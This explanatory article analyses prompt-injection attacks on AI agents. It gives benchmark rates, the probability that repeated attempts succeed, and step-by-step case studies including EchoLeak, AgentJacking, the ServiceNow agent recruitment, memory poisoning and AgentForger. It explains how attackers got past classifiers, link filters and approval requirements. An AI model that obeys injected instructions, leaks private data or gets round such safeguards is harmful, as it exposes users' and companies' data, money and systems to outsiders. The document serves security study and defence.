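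OpenAI's second set came from Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Gray Swan tested Astra, with safeguards on, against 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions of early 2026. The attacks aimed to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The competitors had written these attacks by April, months before Astra came out, so they hadn't adapted them to its defences.

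Anthropic also reported results on a Gray Swan benchmark for Claude Opus 5, released in July. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the newer model did as well or better on every injection test in the document, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

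Gray Swan also publishes results itself, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results on injection in late 2026. Two models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, did far worse. They were Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

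| Model | Who published the figure | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan | 64.7% |
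| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | 94.3% |

The table lists GPT-5.6 Sol twice, with results seven percentage points apart, although Gray Swan supplied the benchmark both times. The attacks or the settings must have differed, so small differences between rows from different publishers mean little. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large for such differences to explain. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, with no further protection, should expect a persistent attacker to succeed.

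Gray Swan funds its public evaluations independently and controls what it publishes, but OpenAI works with it on testing and Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks. *FrontierBreach*, a rival benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, hides its attacks in long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor claims that FrontierBreach has the highest success rates against leading models from every provider, and that it is the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's figure of 2.5%.

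A flagship model's score may not hold for the rest of its family. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's generation, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. The other 2.87% succeeded, which is nearly fourteen times Astra's rate, though the two tests may have differed. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, so OpenAI's tests show far more success for indirect attacks, which an outsider can use against somebody else's agent.

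### The setting and the safeguards

A model's resistance to hijacking can vary widely with the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate over 200 attempts was 57.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes these as tests with adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to what the agent does.

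Safeguards made a much larger difference for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, working in a web browser. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without them and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from outside the model's training, so a business that builds an agent on the same model without equivalent safeguards may see a rate closer to 31.5%. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 scenarios, though that test also ran in Anthropic's own software.

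VentureBeat also points out that success rates per attempt and per scenario measure different things. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds once in each of 20, the rate per attempt is 2% but the rate per scenario is 20%. The rate per scenario better shows whether an attacker who keeps trying will get in, which is what a company wants to know.

Whether the attacker can adapt matters even more. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors. Researchers have broken many published defences by designing attacks around the particular defence. A fixed set of attacks, such as the one Gray Swan ran on Astra, allows a fair comparison between models but may underestimate what someone could do after studying one of them for a month.

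The rates can also exaggerate the danger. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts across its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working system. The testers select strong attacks, and many real attackers will be less skilled. A company may also have other controls that stop a hijacked agent from doing harm.

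### Why one per cent may not be low enough

Anthropic has reported a 1% attack success rate against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. A short calculation supports that description. If each try succeeds with probability 1%, it fails with probability 0.99. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all 100 of them fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. So the chance of at least one success is

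1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If each of *n* independent tries succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 tries, a developer would need to reduce the success rate per try to about 0.01%.

Published results show that real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for one, ten and 100 attempts against a model from 2025. The table compares these and some of the later figures with the formula's predictions, which are based on the rate for a single attempt.

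| Model and setting | One try | Number of tries | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The reported figure is lower every time, probably because an average hides differences between scenarios. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are immune to injection and that each try at the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries at a randomly chosen task have only about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because tries at an immune task always fail. In the extreme case, where injection always works on one task in 100 and never works on the rest, repeating the attack on the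 same task doesn't help the attacker.

Outcomes are also not independent when an attacker sends the same text to many targets. If 100 companies run the same model with similar settings, the text may work on most of them or on almost none. At a 1% success rate, the attacker still expects one success per 100 targets, but many attempts may fail before one text breaks into dozens of companies at once.

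The formula also leaves out what attackers and defenders learn from failed attempts. An attacker who adapts after failing may succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one whose early failures alert the defender may succeed less often. But if an agent ignores a malicious email without reporting it, its owner may not know about the attempt.

Even at the lowest recent success rates, an attacker may succeed by trying many times. At the 0.21% that OpenAI measured for Astra, 100 independent tries would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, and about 330 tries would have an even chance. A public mailbox can receive that many messages in a day.

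## How does one injected instruction reach several systems?

When an injected instruction gets past a model's defences, the model writes a tool call it shouldn't, and what happens next depends on the systems that receive the call. Suppose a supplier's email gets a procurement agent to look up a rival's contract and send it to an outside address. The contract store and the mail service both accept the agent's credentials, so the first returns the document and the second delivers the message. Neither service receives the supplier's email, so neither can tell that an outsider's instruction caused the request.

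The attacker has used both systems without having an account on either. Narrower permissions would help only a little. Surapani and colleagues point out that a standard permission to send email doesn't specify the task, the recipients or what the message may contain. The permission therefore allows the agent to send the contract to the outside address.

Suppose a hypothetical company protects three systems with separate passwords, and an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing each one. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If an agent holds credentials for all three and follows 1% of injected instructions, the attacker's chance rises to 1%, ten times higher. But many companies use single sign-on, where one password opens everything. The attacker then has a 10% chance of reaching all three systems by stealing that password, which is more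 likely to work than injecting an instruction into the agent.

### Where outside text gains a user's authority

Surapani and colleagues describe an agent's authority as a hierarchy of principals, meaning the people, organisations and programs whose authority matters when the agent calls a tool.

| Layer | Principal | In the procurement example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | User | The employee who asks the agent to pay an invoice |
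| 1 | Operator | The company that set up the agent, chose its tools and gave it credentials |
| 2 | Main agent | The model that plans the work and picks the tools |
| 3 | Sub-agent | A helper that the main agent starts for part of the job, such as reading contracts |
| 4 | Tool | The mailbox, the contract store and the payment system |

Authority starts with the user and should narrow each time it is delegated. An employee can ask only for what the company allows, and a sub-agent that summarises contracts should not inherit the main agent's permission to amend them.

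Text also moves up the hierarchy. The mailbox is in the bottom layer, where the agent controls it, but the agent also reads its messages before deciding what to do next. The supplier who wrote one of those messages has no place in the hierarchy, but when the main agent acts on the message, the resulting call goes back down with the authority of the employee who set the task. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat injection as a way to bypass authorisation, as well as a weakness in the model.

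They recommend keeping one record of who passed authority to whom, and another of where each piece of content came from and where it can go. A system would check both before allowing a call. In the example, the first record would show that the agent may read contracts and send email, and the second would show that the instruction to do so came from a supplier.

The second record is much harder to keep because the host program can list the passages in the model's input but can't easily identify which one led to the call. Blocking every call that follows an outsider's email also blocks the genuine invoice.

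Sub-agents make the origin of a request harder to trace. The main agent usually gives a sub-agent its own summary of the task, and Surapani and colleagues warn that context can disappear at each handover. A sub-agent might receive an instruction to fetch a contract without the email that prompted it. The instruction appears to come from the main agent, which the sub-agent has good reason to obey. The sub-agent's credential may identify the running program but not the user, so the contract store has even less information about the request than the sub-agent does.

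### Permissions that are harmless one by one

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", sets out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data by misleading an agent's model: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. His test is popular partly because a person can apply it without knowing anything about the model.

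If an agent meets only two of the conditions, the theft fails.

| The agent has | It lacks | What an attacker can do by injection |
|---|---|---|
| Private data and untrusted content | An outward channel | Misdirect the agent, but not receive what it reads |
| Untrusted content and an outward channel | Private data | Make the agent send messages that contain no secrets |
| Private data and an outward channel | Untrusted content | Nothing, because the attacker's text never reaches the agent |

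Adding a single connector can give an agent the last of the conditions an attacker needs to steal data. Web browsing is fairly safe for an agent that has no private data. But if an agent already reads the company's contracts, web browsing exposes it to text written by strangers and gives it a way to send data out.

Willison thinks MCP makes it easy to end up with all three conditions because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. Sometimes a single tool server is enough. His example is GitHub's server for agents, which could read bug reports that anyone can file on a public project, read the user's private code, and open a pull request, a proposed change that can carry the private material out.

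The channels an agent can use to send data out are also easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link as such a channel, because the address of a page or image can contain stolen text. Whoever runs the site at that address receives the text when the request arrives.

He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of leak since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave, though the models could still be misled. A vendor can do this for its own product, but not for a set of tools that a customer has put together. Surapani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the research literature. They list bounds on aggregation, meaning limits on what a series of individually permitted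 calls can do together, among the main unsolved problems.

Willison's conditions cover only data theft. An attacker can redirect a payment even if the company has stopped the agent from sending email or opening web pages. If an email gets the procurement agent to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, the next payment run sends the money to the attacker through the company's own bank.

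Some changes also create a new way for data to leave. An agent that can't send email might still be able to share a private folder with an outside address, or add a rule that forwards an employee's mail. An agent that can run programs on a computer can do anything the computer allows, including sending data out.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security's research arm, Aim Labs, told Microsoft that it could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending someone an email. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's own material. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's disclosure, reports that Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, OneDrive files, Office documents, SharePoint sites and Teams chats on the employee's behalf. Although only employees could use Copilot, anyone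 could put text where it searched by emailing one of them.

The attack had five steps:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email. Microsoft had a classifier, a program trained to recognise injections, that screened text before it reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the employee, with no mention of AI or Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot searched for relevant material. The email was long and covered many routine workplace subjects, such as the onboarding of new staff, so it matched a wide range of questions.
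3. Copilot put passages from the email into the model's input beside the employee's private material. The email's instructions were to pick out the most sensitive information there and include it in the web address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removed links and images that pointed outside the company. The researchers found a way of writing them that it failed to recognise, so the image stayed in the answer.
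5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. It would contact only a list of approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The service passed the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

The attack used the employee's permission to read company material. The instruction arrived in the mailbox, and the attack took data from whichever other stores had supplied material for the conversation and sent it out through the browser and Teams.

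Copilot had no tool for sending data to outsiders. As Ravia describes it, Copilot searched and answered, which makes it closer to a chatbot than to an agent that sends messages or changes records. A review of its permissions would have shown access to private data and untrusted content but no way to send data out, because that channel came from the way a browser displays an answer.

People called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. The employee did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email, so the attacker couldn't choose when the attack ran. The attacker could take only part of what Copilot could reach. According to Ravia, the attack exposed whatever was in the model's input at the time, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had just fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

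Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025 and Aim published the attack in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Ravia writes that Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected. The timeline in Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025) likewise records no use of the flaw by real attackers as of 12 June, so EchoLeak was a demonstration on a working product.

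Aim's accounts differ on whether organisations using Copilot could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. According to Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, organisations could set Copilot to ignore external email. That would have removed the untrusted content the attack depended on, but Copilot could no longer have helped with messages from customers.

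The researchers found a gap in each of Microsoft's several safeguards. Gruss, of Aim, told Fortune (2025) that the safeguards failed because AI is unpredictable and offers so much to attack. But two of the gaps were ordinary web-security mistakes that programmers know how to fix. A filter missed a way of writing a link, and an approved site passed requests on to unapproved ones. The underlying problem, which Aim named an "LLM scope violation", is that an outsider's email could direct the model's use of internal data. Ravia compares this to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to read protected files for it, which is the confused deputy again. Aim sells a product that it says blocks such violations, so it has a commercial reason to present them as a new class of threat.

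### What Copilot saved the attacker

An attacker would usually reach the same data by stealing the employee's Microsoft 365 login. The attacker would send a phishing email, get the employee to type a password into a fake page, and probably have to defeat a second check, such as a code on the employee's phone. After logging in, the attacker would search the mailbox, files and chats, decide what was valuable, and copy it.

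EchoLeak removed the need to deceive a person or log in. Copilot also did the searching, so the attacker didn't have to know what the company had or where it kept it. Some traditional attacks had the first advantage too. In 2021, intruders read email on many companies' Microsoft Exchange servers through software flaws that required neither a click nor a password. An article from United Nations University, which emphasizes the first advantage most, is therefore too sweeping when it argues that traditional attacks require someone to click a link, download a file or enter a password.

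A stolen login would still have been better for an attacker in some ways. It gives access to the same data, because Copilot could read only what the employee could. The thief can use it at any time, download whole folders and keep returning until the company notices. With EchoLeak, the attacker had to wait for the employee to ask Copilot a suitable question, and got only what would fit in a web address. EchoLeak was also harder to prepare than a phishing email, because the researchers had to find and combine several flaws in Microsoft's product. But until Microsoft fixed them, an attacker could have reused the method against any company with a similar set-up.

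### AgentJacking

A coding agent can usually do far more than Copilot could, because developers let it run programs on their own computers. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) described an attack that uses this ability, which the company called AgentJacking. The attack entered through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps so that developers can fix the errors.

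A website that uses Sentry has to let visitors' browsers send error reports. Sentry therefore gives each project a public key, which can submit reports but can't read them, and tells developers they can safely include it in the website's code. Anyone who looks at the code can copy the key and submit a report about an error that never happened. Before coding agents, this was mostly a nuisance, because a developer would read the false report and perhaps waste time on it.

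Tenet's false reports included a section that looked like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. It recommended running a diagnostic package, a bundle of code that Tenet had written and published. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the reports through Sentry's MCP server, read the advice, and downloaded and ran the package.

The package ran with the developer's own permissions. According to Tenet, a malicious package could have reached keys for Amazon's cloud service, access tokens for GitHub and Sentry, the credentials for the developer's code, and the addresses of private code repositories. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* points out that an attacker could use these to get into the company's build system and cloud servers. One false report in an error log could therefore give an attacker access to a developer's laptop and then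 to the systems that run the company's products.

Sentry's MCP server had the valid credential it needed to return the reports. The agent was running as the developer, so the computer let it run packages. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, claims that because every action in the attack is authorised, no security control catches it. That claim goes too far, since a company that let its computers install only approved packages would have stopped this attack.

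Vaughan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, makes a related objection about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment without internet access. Vaughan argues that a malicious package could run there but couldn't send anything out. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, Tenet includes Codex among the agents it hijacked. Codex would have needed internet access to download the package, so Tenet's tests probably gave it wider permissions than the default. If so, the same false report could seriously harm one developer but not another who runs the same agent with default permissions.

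### How many organisations ran the package

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with Sentry keys that an attacker could use to send them false reports. The attack works only if a developer at the organisation connects a coding agent to Sentry, and the count doesn't show how many organisations have such developers.

The number that ran the package is less certain. According to Tenet's post, more than 100 agents acted on false reports in controlled testing, and there were confirmed cases at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread puts the figure at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. The two figures aren't interchangeable, because one organisation can run several agents.

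The Next Web also reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests, but doesn't give the number of attempts. That rate is little help in predicting what would happen to a randomly chosen company. If all 2,388 organisations had received a false report, just over 100 responses would be a rate of about 4%. The Next Web adds that agents in Tenet's tests ran the code even after being told to ignore untrusted data, so such instructions were a poor defence.

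The researchers demonstrated AgentJacking on other people's working systems. The Japanese technology site @IT, summarising an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, says the demonstration differed from a real attack only in that it caused no loss of data. According to @IT, the package only tried to contact a server that the researchers ran, but Vaughan writes that it also looked for credentials on the developer's machine. Hackread and The Next Web don't report whether the organisations had agreed to take part.

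Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026, six days before publishing. Sentry added a filter that blocks the specific text in Tenet's demonstration but declined to make a deeper change, calling the problem "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web. The reply has some merit, because Sentry has to accept reports from strangers' browsers, and a genuine report may contain almost any text. Vaughan adds that Sentry left the underlying fix to the companies that make models and agents. But the weakness remains, because the filter does not block reworded versions of the text.

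Tenet later found another route through Sentry. SecurityWeek reports that Sentry's AI agent, Seer, read a crafted error report and adopted the false fix as its own recommendation. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. The coding agent had received the advice from Seer rather than from a stranger's error report, which is the loss of context that Surapani and colleagues warn about.

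### What the coding agent saved the attacker

Attackers could run code on developers' computers long before coding agents existed. In a well-documented real attack in August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. @IT's account of the attack makes it possible to compare the steps.

| Step | Nx | AgentJacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a way in | Exploit a flaw in the project's automated workflow and steal the token for publishing its packages | Copy a public key from a website |
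| Publish the code | Release malicious packages under the trusted Nx name | Release a package under any name |
| Get a developer's computer to run it | Wait for developers to install the package | Send a false error report and wait for a developer to ask an agent for help |
| Result | Thousands of secrets lost from hundreds of organisations | No reported loss of data |

The Nx attackers had to break into a project that developers already trusted, because few developers would install an unknown package. An attacker using AgentJacking doesn't need a trusted name, because the agent may run an unknown package recommended in an error report. A careful developer who read the same report might look up the package first, or wonder why Sentry was recommending it.

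The attacker still has to write the malicious package and run a server to receive the stolen data. Once the package starts, it works like any other malware and no longer needs the agent. A package published under a trusted name also reaches everyone who installs it, whereas a false error report affects only developers who have connected an agent to Sentry and let it run commands. AgentJacking is easier to attempt and to aim at a chosen company, but the Nx method can reach far more victims.

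Nx is only partly a conventional comparison, because its malware also looked for AI coding tools on each computer and told them to search for secrets. @IT reports that some of the tools refused and that the attackers had to make their code wait for slow ones. The attackers left the search for valuable files to the AI, and that search was also one of the steps Copilot performed in EchoLeak.

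## How does a compromise spread to other agents and outlast the first session?

When Sentry's agent, Seer, repeated a stranger's false advice and a coding agent acted on it, the attack passed from one agent to another. Some products let agents routinely hand parts of a task to other agents that have the tools they lack. An attacker who misdirects the first agent may get to use the second agent's permissions and those of any agent the second can call.

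Reviewing agents one at a time can miss risks that arise from how they work together. Suppose a company runs five agents with three different tools each, and any agent can ask any other for help. Someone reviewing the agent that reads customers' messages would find three harmless tools, but an attacker who misdirects that agent could in principle use all fifteen. A group of agents can also meet Willison's three conditions for data theft even if no single agent does, such as when one reads strangers' text, another opens private records, and a third sends email.

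Each handover is also a chance for the attack to fail, because the next model may refuse. If each agent passes on a malicious request half the time, an attack that needs two handovers works a quarter of the time. But a handover can omit the text that prompted the request, which leaves the next model with less reason to refuse.

### The ServiceNow demonstration

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how an attacker could use ServiceNow's Now Assist agents to attack a customer. He set up two of the ready-made agents for an administrator. One read and summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's.

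As this user, Costello filed a ticket and hid instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy a confidential ticket's contents into the new one, or find another agent to do it if it couldn't. When the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, the platform found the records agent, which made the copy. The ordinary user could then open the ticket and read the confidential text. The attack needed no email or web request because the attacker already had an account that could see the result.

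The records agent had the tools that the first agent lacked, and it ran with the administrator's access. By default, Now Assist agents have the rights of whoever started the conversation. If a junior support worker had started it, the agents should have been able to copy only what that worker could read. In other tests, Costello got agents to give the administrator role to an attacker's account and to email records out of the company.

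The attack worked even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout, but only where agents could use their tools without a person's approval. It also relied on ServiceNow's default settings, which grouped agents that shared a chat channel into one team and let them discover each other, often without the customer realising.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended the agents to behave this way, and it updated its documentation to make the settings clearer. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming precisely because "it isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow can fairly call the agents' ability to find each other a feature, and customers can separate the agents or require approval, but a customer who had accepted the defaults might not have known there was anything to change. AppOmni also had something to sell. On 19 November 2025, it announced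 a product that blocks prompt injection against ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025).

ServiceNow patched a different flaw that AppOmni had found, but the patch did not change how agents recruit each other. The flaw could have let someone without an account impersonate a legitimate user. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025 and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

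### Text that copies itself

An attack can also spread between agents that belong to different people if each agent sends messages that the next one reads. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 attacks on language-model applications, traces this idea to Morris II, a research demonstration from March 2024. Morris II was an email whose hidden instructions led an AI email assistant to copy them into the messages it sent. Assistants that read those messages could then do the same. In December 2025, a demonstration called AgentHopper spread between coding agents through the repositories where developers share their work.

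Whether such an attack keeps spreading depends on a simple product:

new infections per infected agent = other agents it reaches × chance that each one passes the text on

An outbreak grows if each infected agent infects more than one other on average, and dies out if it infects fewer. At a 1% success rate, each infected agent would have to reach more than 100 others for the outbreak to grow, and at 0.2%, more than 500. An email assistant that answers a few dozen people would fall well short of either number, while one that writes to a large mailing list might not. These rates are averages, though, and a worm that worked on one widely used assistant could spread quickly among its users even if most attacks on that assistant failed.

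### False memories

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers often give an agent a memory, a separate store of notes about its user and its past work. When a session ends, or sometimes during it, the agent or another program selects what to save. At the start of a later session, the host program adds saved notes to the model's input.

An attacker can use an agent's memory to turn a single exposure into a lasting one. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as the user's preference and forward every later invoice as well. Deleting the email wouldn't help, because the agent would still have the saved note. The note may also look more trustworthy than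 the email did, since it now appears among the user's own preferences.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish planting instructions in an assistant's saved memory from planting them in a mailbox or shared document store, where they do nothing until a search retrieves them. The email in EchoLeak had to be retrieved this way. Some assistants add their saved memories to every new conversation, so a false entry there doesn't have to match a search. However, a shared document can affect every employee whose agent retrieves it, while a personal memory affects only one.

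*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence. The attacker could only tamper with a document that the user gave to the assistant, and could not see the user's memory or take part in later conversations. The researchers built 700 pairs, each matching a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory they wanted the assistant to save. The false memory concerned the user's beliefs or preferences in 500 pairs, and in the other 200 it was meant to change how an agent used its tools, for example by making it upload exported files to an outside address. An attempt counted as a success only if the saved memory had the intended meaning.

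They then tested 400 of the false memories, half of each kind, in new sessions without the original document. They tested beliefs and preferences in short conversations, and tool use in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

Models varied widely in how many false memories they saved. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, saved up to 99.8%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 saved up to 95%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change tool use. When a later session retrieved a false memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model.

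The attack works only if the agent saves the entry, retrieves it later and acts on it, so its overall success rate is the three steps' success rates multiplied together. If each step worked 80% of the time, the whole attack would work about half the time. In tests where a separate program managed the memory, Pulipaka and colleagues measured end-to-end success rates of 41.0–73.9% for conversations. For agents' actions, the rate reached 66% when the later task was close to the attacker's goal.

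That last condition matters a great deal because a false memory about exported files can't do much until the user exports a file, and an attacker has no control over when that happens. The researchers had also refined their attack text automatically over many rounds, and reworded some of the memories so that likely questions would retrieve them. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly objects that an earlier attack, whose creators claimed that over 95% of their attempts reached the agent's memory, was tested largely in idealised or controlled settings.

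The design of an agent's memory also affects whether an attack persists. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack by email and calendar invitation that, in only 16 scenarios, reached the agent's memory in 98% of tests on average and later changed its behaviour in 60%. The two memory systems that sometimes kept the attack out, Mem0 and ExpeL, both rewrite content before saving it, and the attacker's instructions did not always survive the rewriting. Rewriting is not a reliable defence, because a summary can preserve an instruction's meaning. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems, including Mem0, on sequences of up to 60 tasks and found all of them susceptible. When they adapted the attack text to each system, the attack's success rose by about 2% to 31%.

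Yang and colleagues also looked at how a false memory lasts. The original entry can stay in the store, and an agent that acts on it may also save a record of what it did, which creates a second entry with the same instruction. Deleting the original may therefore leave copies behind.

### AgentForger

In July 2026, the security company Zenity published an attack that left behind an entire agent. The attack involved Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature for businesses. An employee describes an agent in ordinary language, and a builder program sets it up. The employee normally chooses the agent's connectors, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it.

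Zenity Labs, the company's research arm, found that a link to the builder could contain instructions, which the builder carried out as soon as the page opened. An attacker could hide a link containing their own instructions in an ordinary-looking email and wait for an employee to click. This is a form of cross-site request forgery, a browser attack that exploits a user's logged-in session. Zenity called its version AgentForger because the forged request produced a working agent.

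The employee had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have at least one connector already authorised. After the click, the builder did the rest:

1. It created an agent under the employee's account and attached connectors that the employee had approved earlier, such as Outlook, Slack and Teams. Because the approvals already existed, no consent screen appeared.
2. It turned off the requirement for a person to approve sensitive actions.
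3. It published the agent and gave it twelve hourly schedules, five minutes apart, so that it ran every five minutes.
4. It started a preview, which ran the agent on the employee's real accounts.

On each run, the agent checked the employee's mailbox for orders from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results. The attacker could give it a new task at any time by sending an email.

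In a second post, Zenity Labs describes what the agent did in a test organisation. It mapped the staff, their roles and their projects from email, chat and calendars. It found a merger term sheet and a file of employees' pay, and it took passwords from Slack messages. It also used the employee's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), phishing from inside the company could create more compromised agents, so AgentForger could spread as well as persist.

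An attacker who gets into a mailbox by ordinary means can also leave something behind, such as a rule that forwards copies of incoming mail, but that rule can do nothing else. The forged agent could search several systems, judge which files mattered and write to colleagues. It could also take on tasks that the attacker hadn't thought of when the employee clicked the link.

Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no detected abuse, so AgentForger is known only as a demonstration. Zenity had also named a second cause. The builder let the same instructions switch off the approvals meant to restrain the agent. The fix doesn't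 by itself change that, though an attacker would now need another way to give the builder instructions.

### The stages of promptware

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" is no longer an adequate name for attacks like these because it describes only how they begin. They propose "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages adapted from the "kill chain" that security analysts use to describe conventional intrusions. The table shows how many of their 36 cases, which date from February 2023 to January 2026, include each stage. AgentForger appeared too late for their review, but its steps fit the same scheme.

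| Stage | What the attacker does | Cases (of 36) | In AgentForger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets instructions into the model's input | 36 | The tampered link |
| Privilege escalation | Gets the model past its safety training or its developer's rules | 33 | A search for passwords presented as a security exercise |
| Reconnaissance | Uses the model to find out what it can reach | 1 | The map of staff and projects |
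| Persistence | Keeps instructions where a later session will load them | 17 | The five-minute schedule |
| Command and control | Sends new orders to a compromised agent | 2 | Orders by email |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other agents, users or systems | 11 | Phishing messages to colleagues |
| Actions on objective | Steals, spends or changes something | 36 | Files and passwords sent to the attacker |

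No case in the review went beyond five stages, whereas AgentForger arguably covers all seven, although some of the matches are loose. Brodt and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp and that attackers may skip or combine stages. Privilege escalation also has a different meaning here. In a conventional intrusion, it means gaining permissions that the first account didn't have, but in promptware it means getting the model to use the application's existing permissions in ways it would otherwise refuse.

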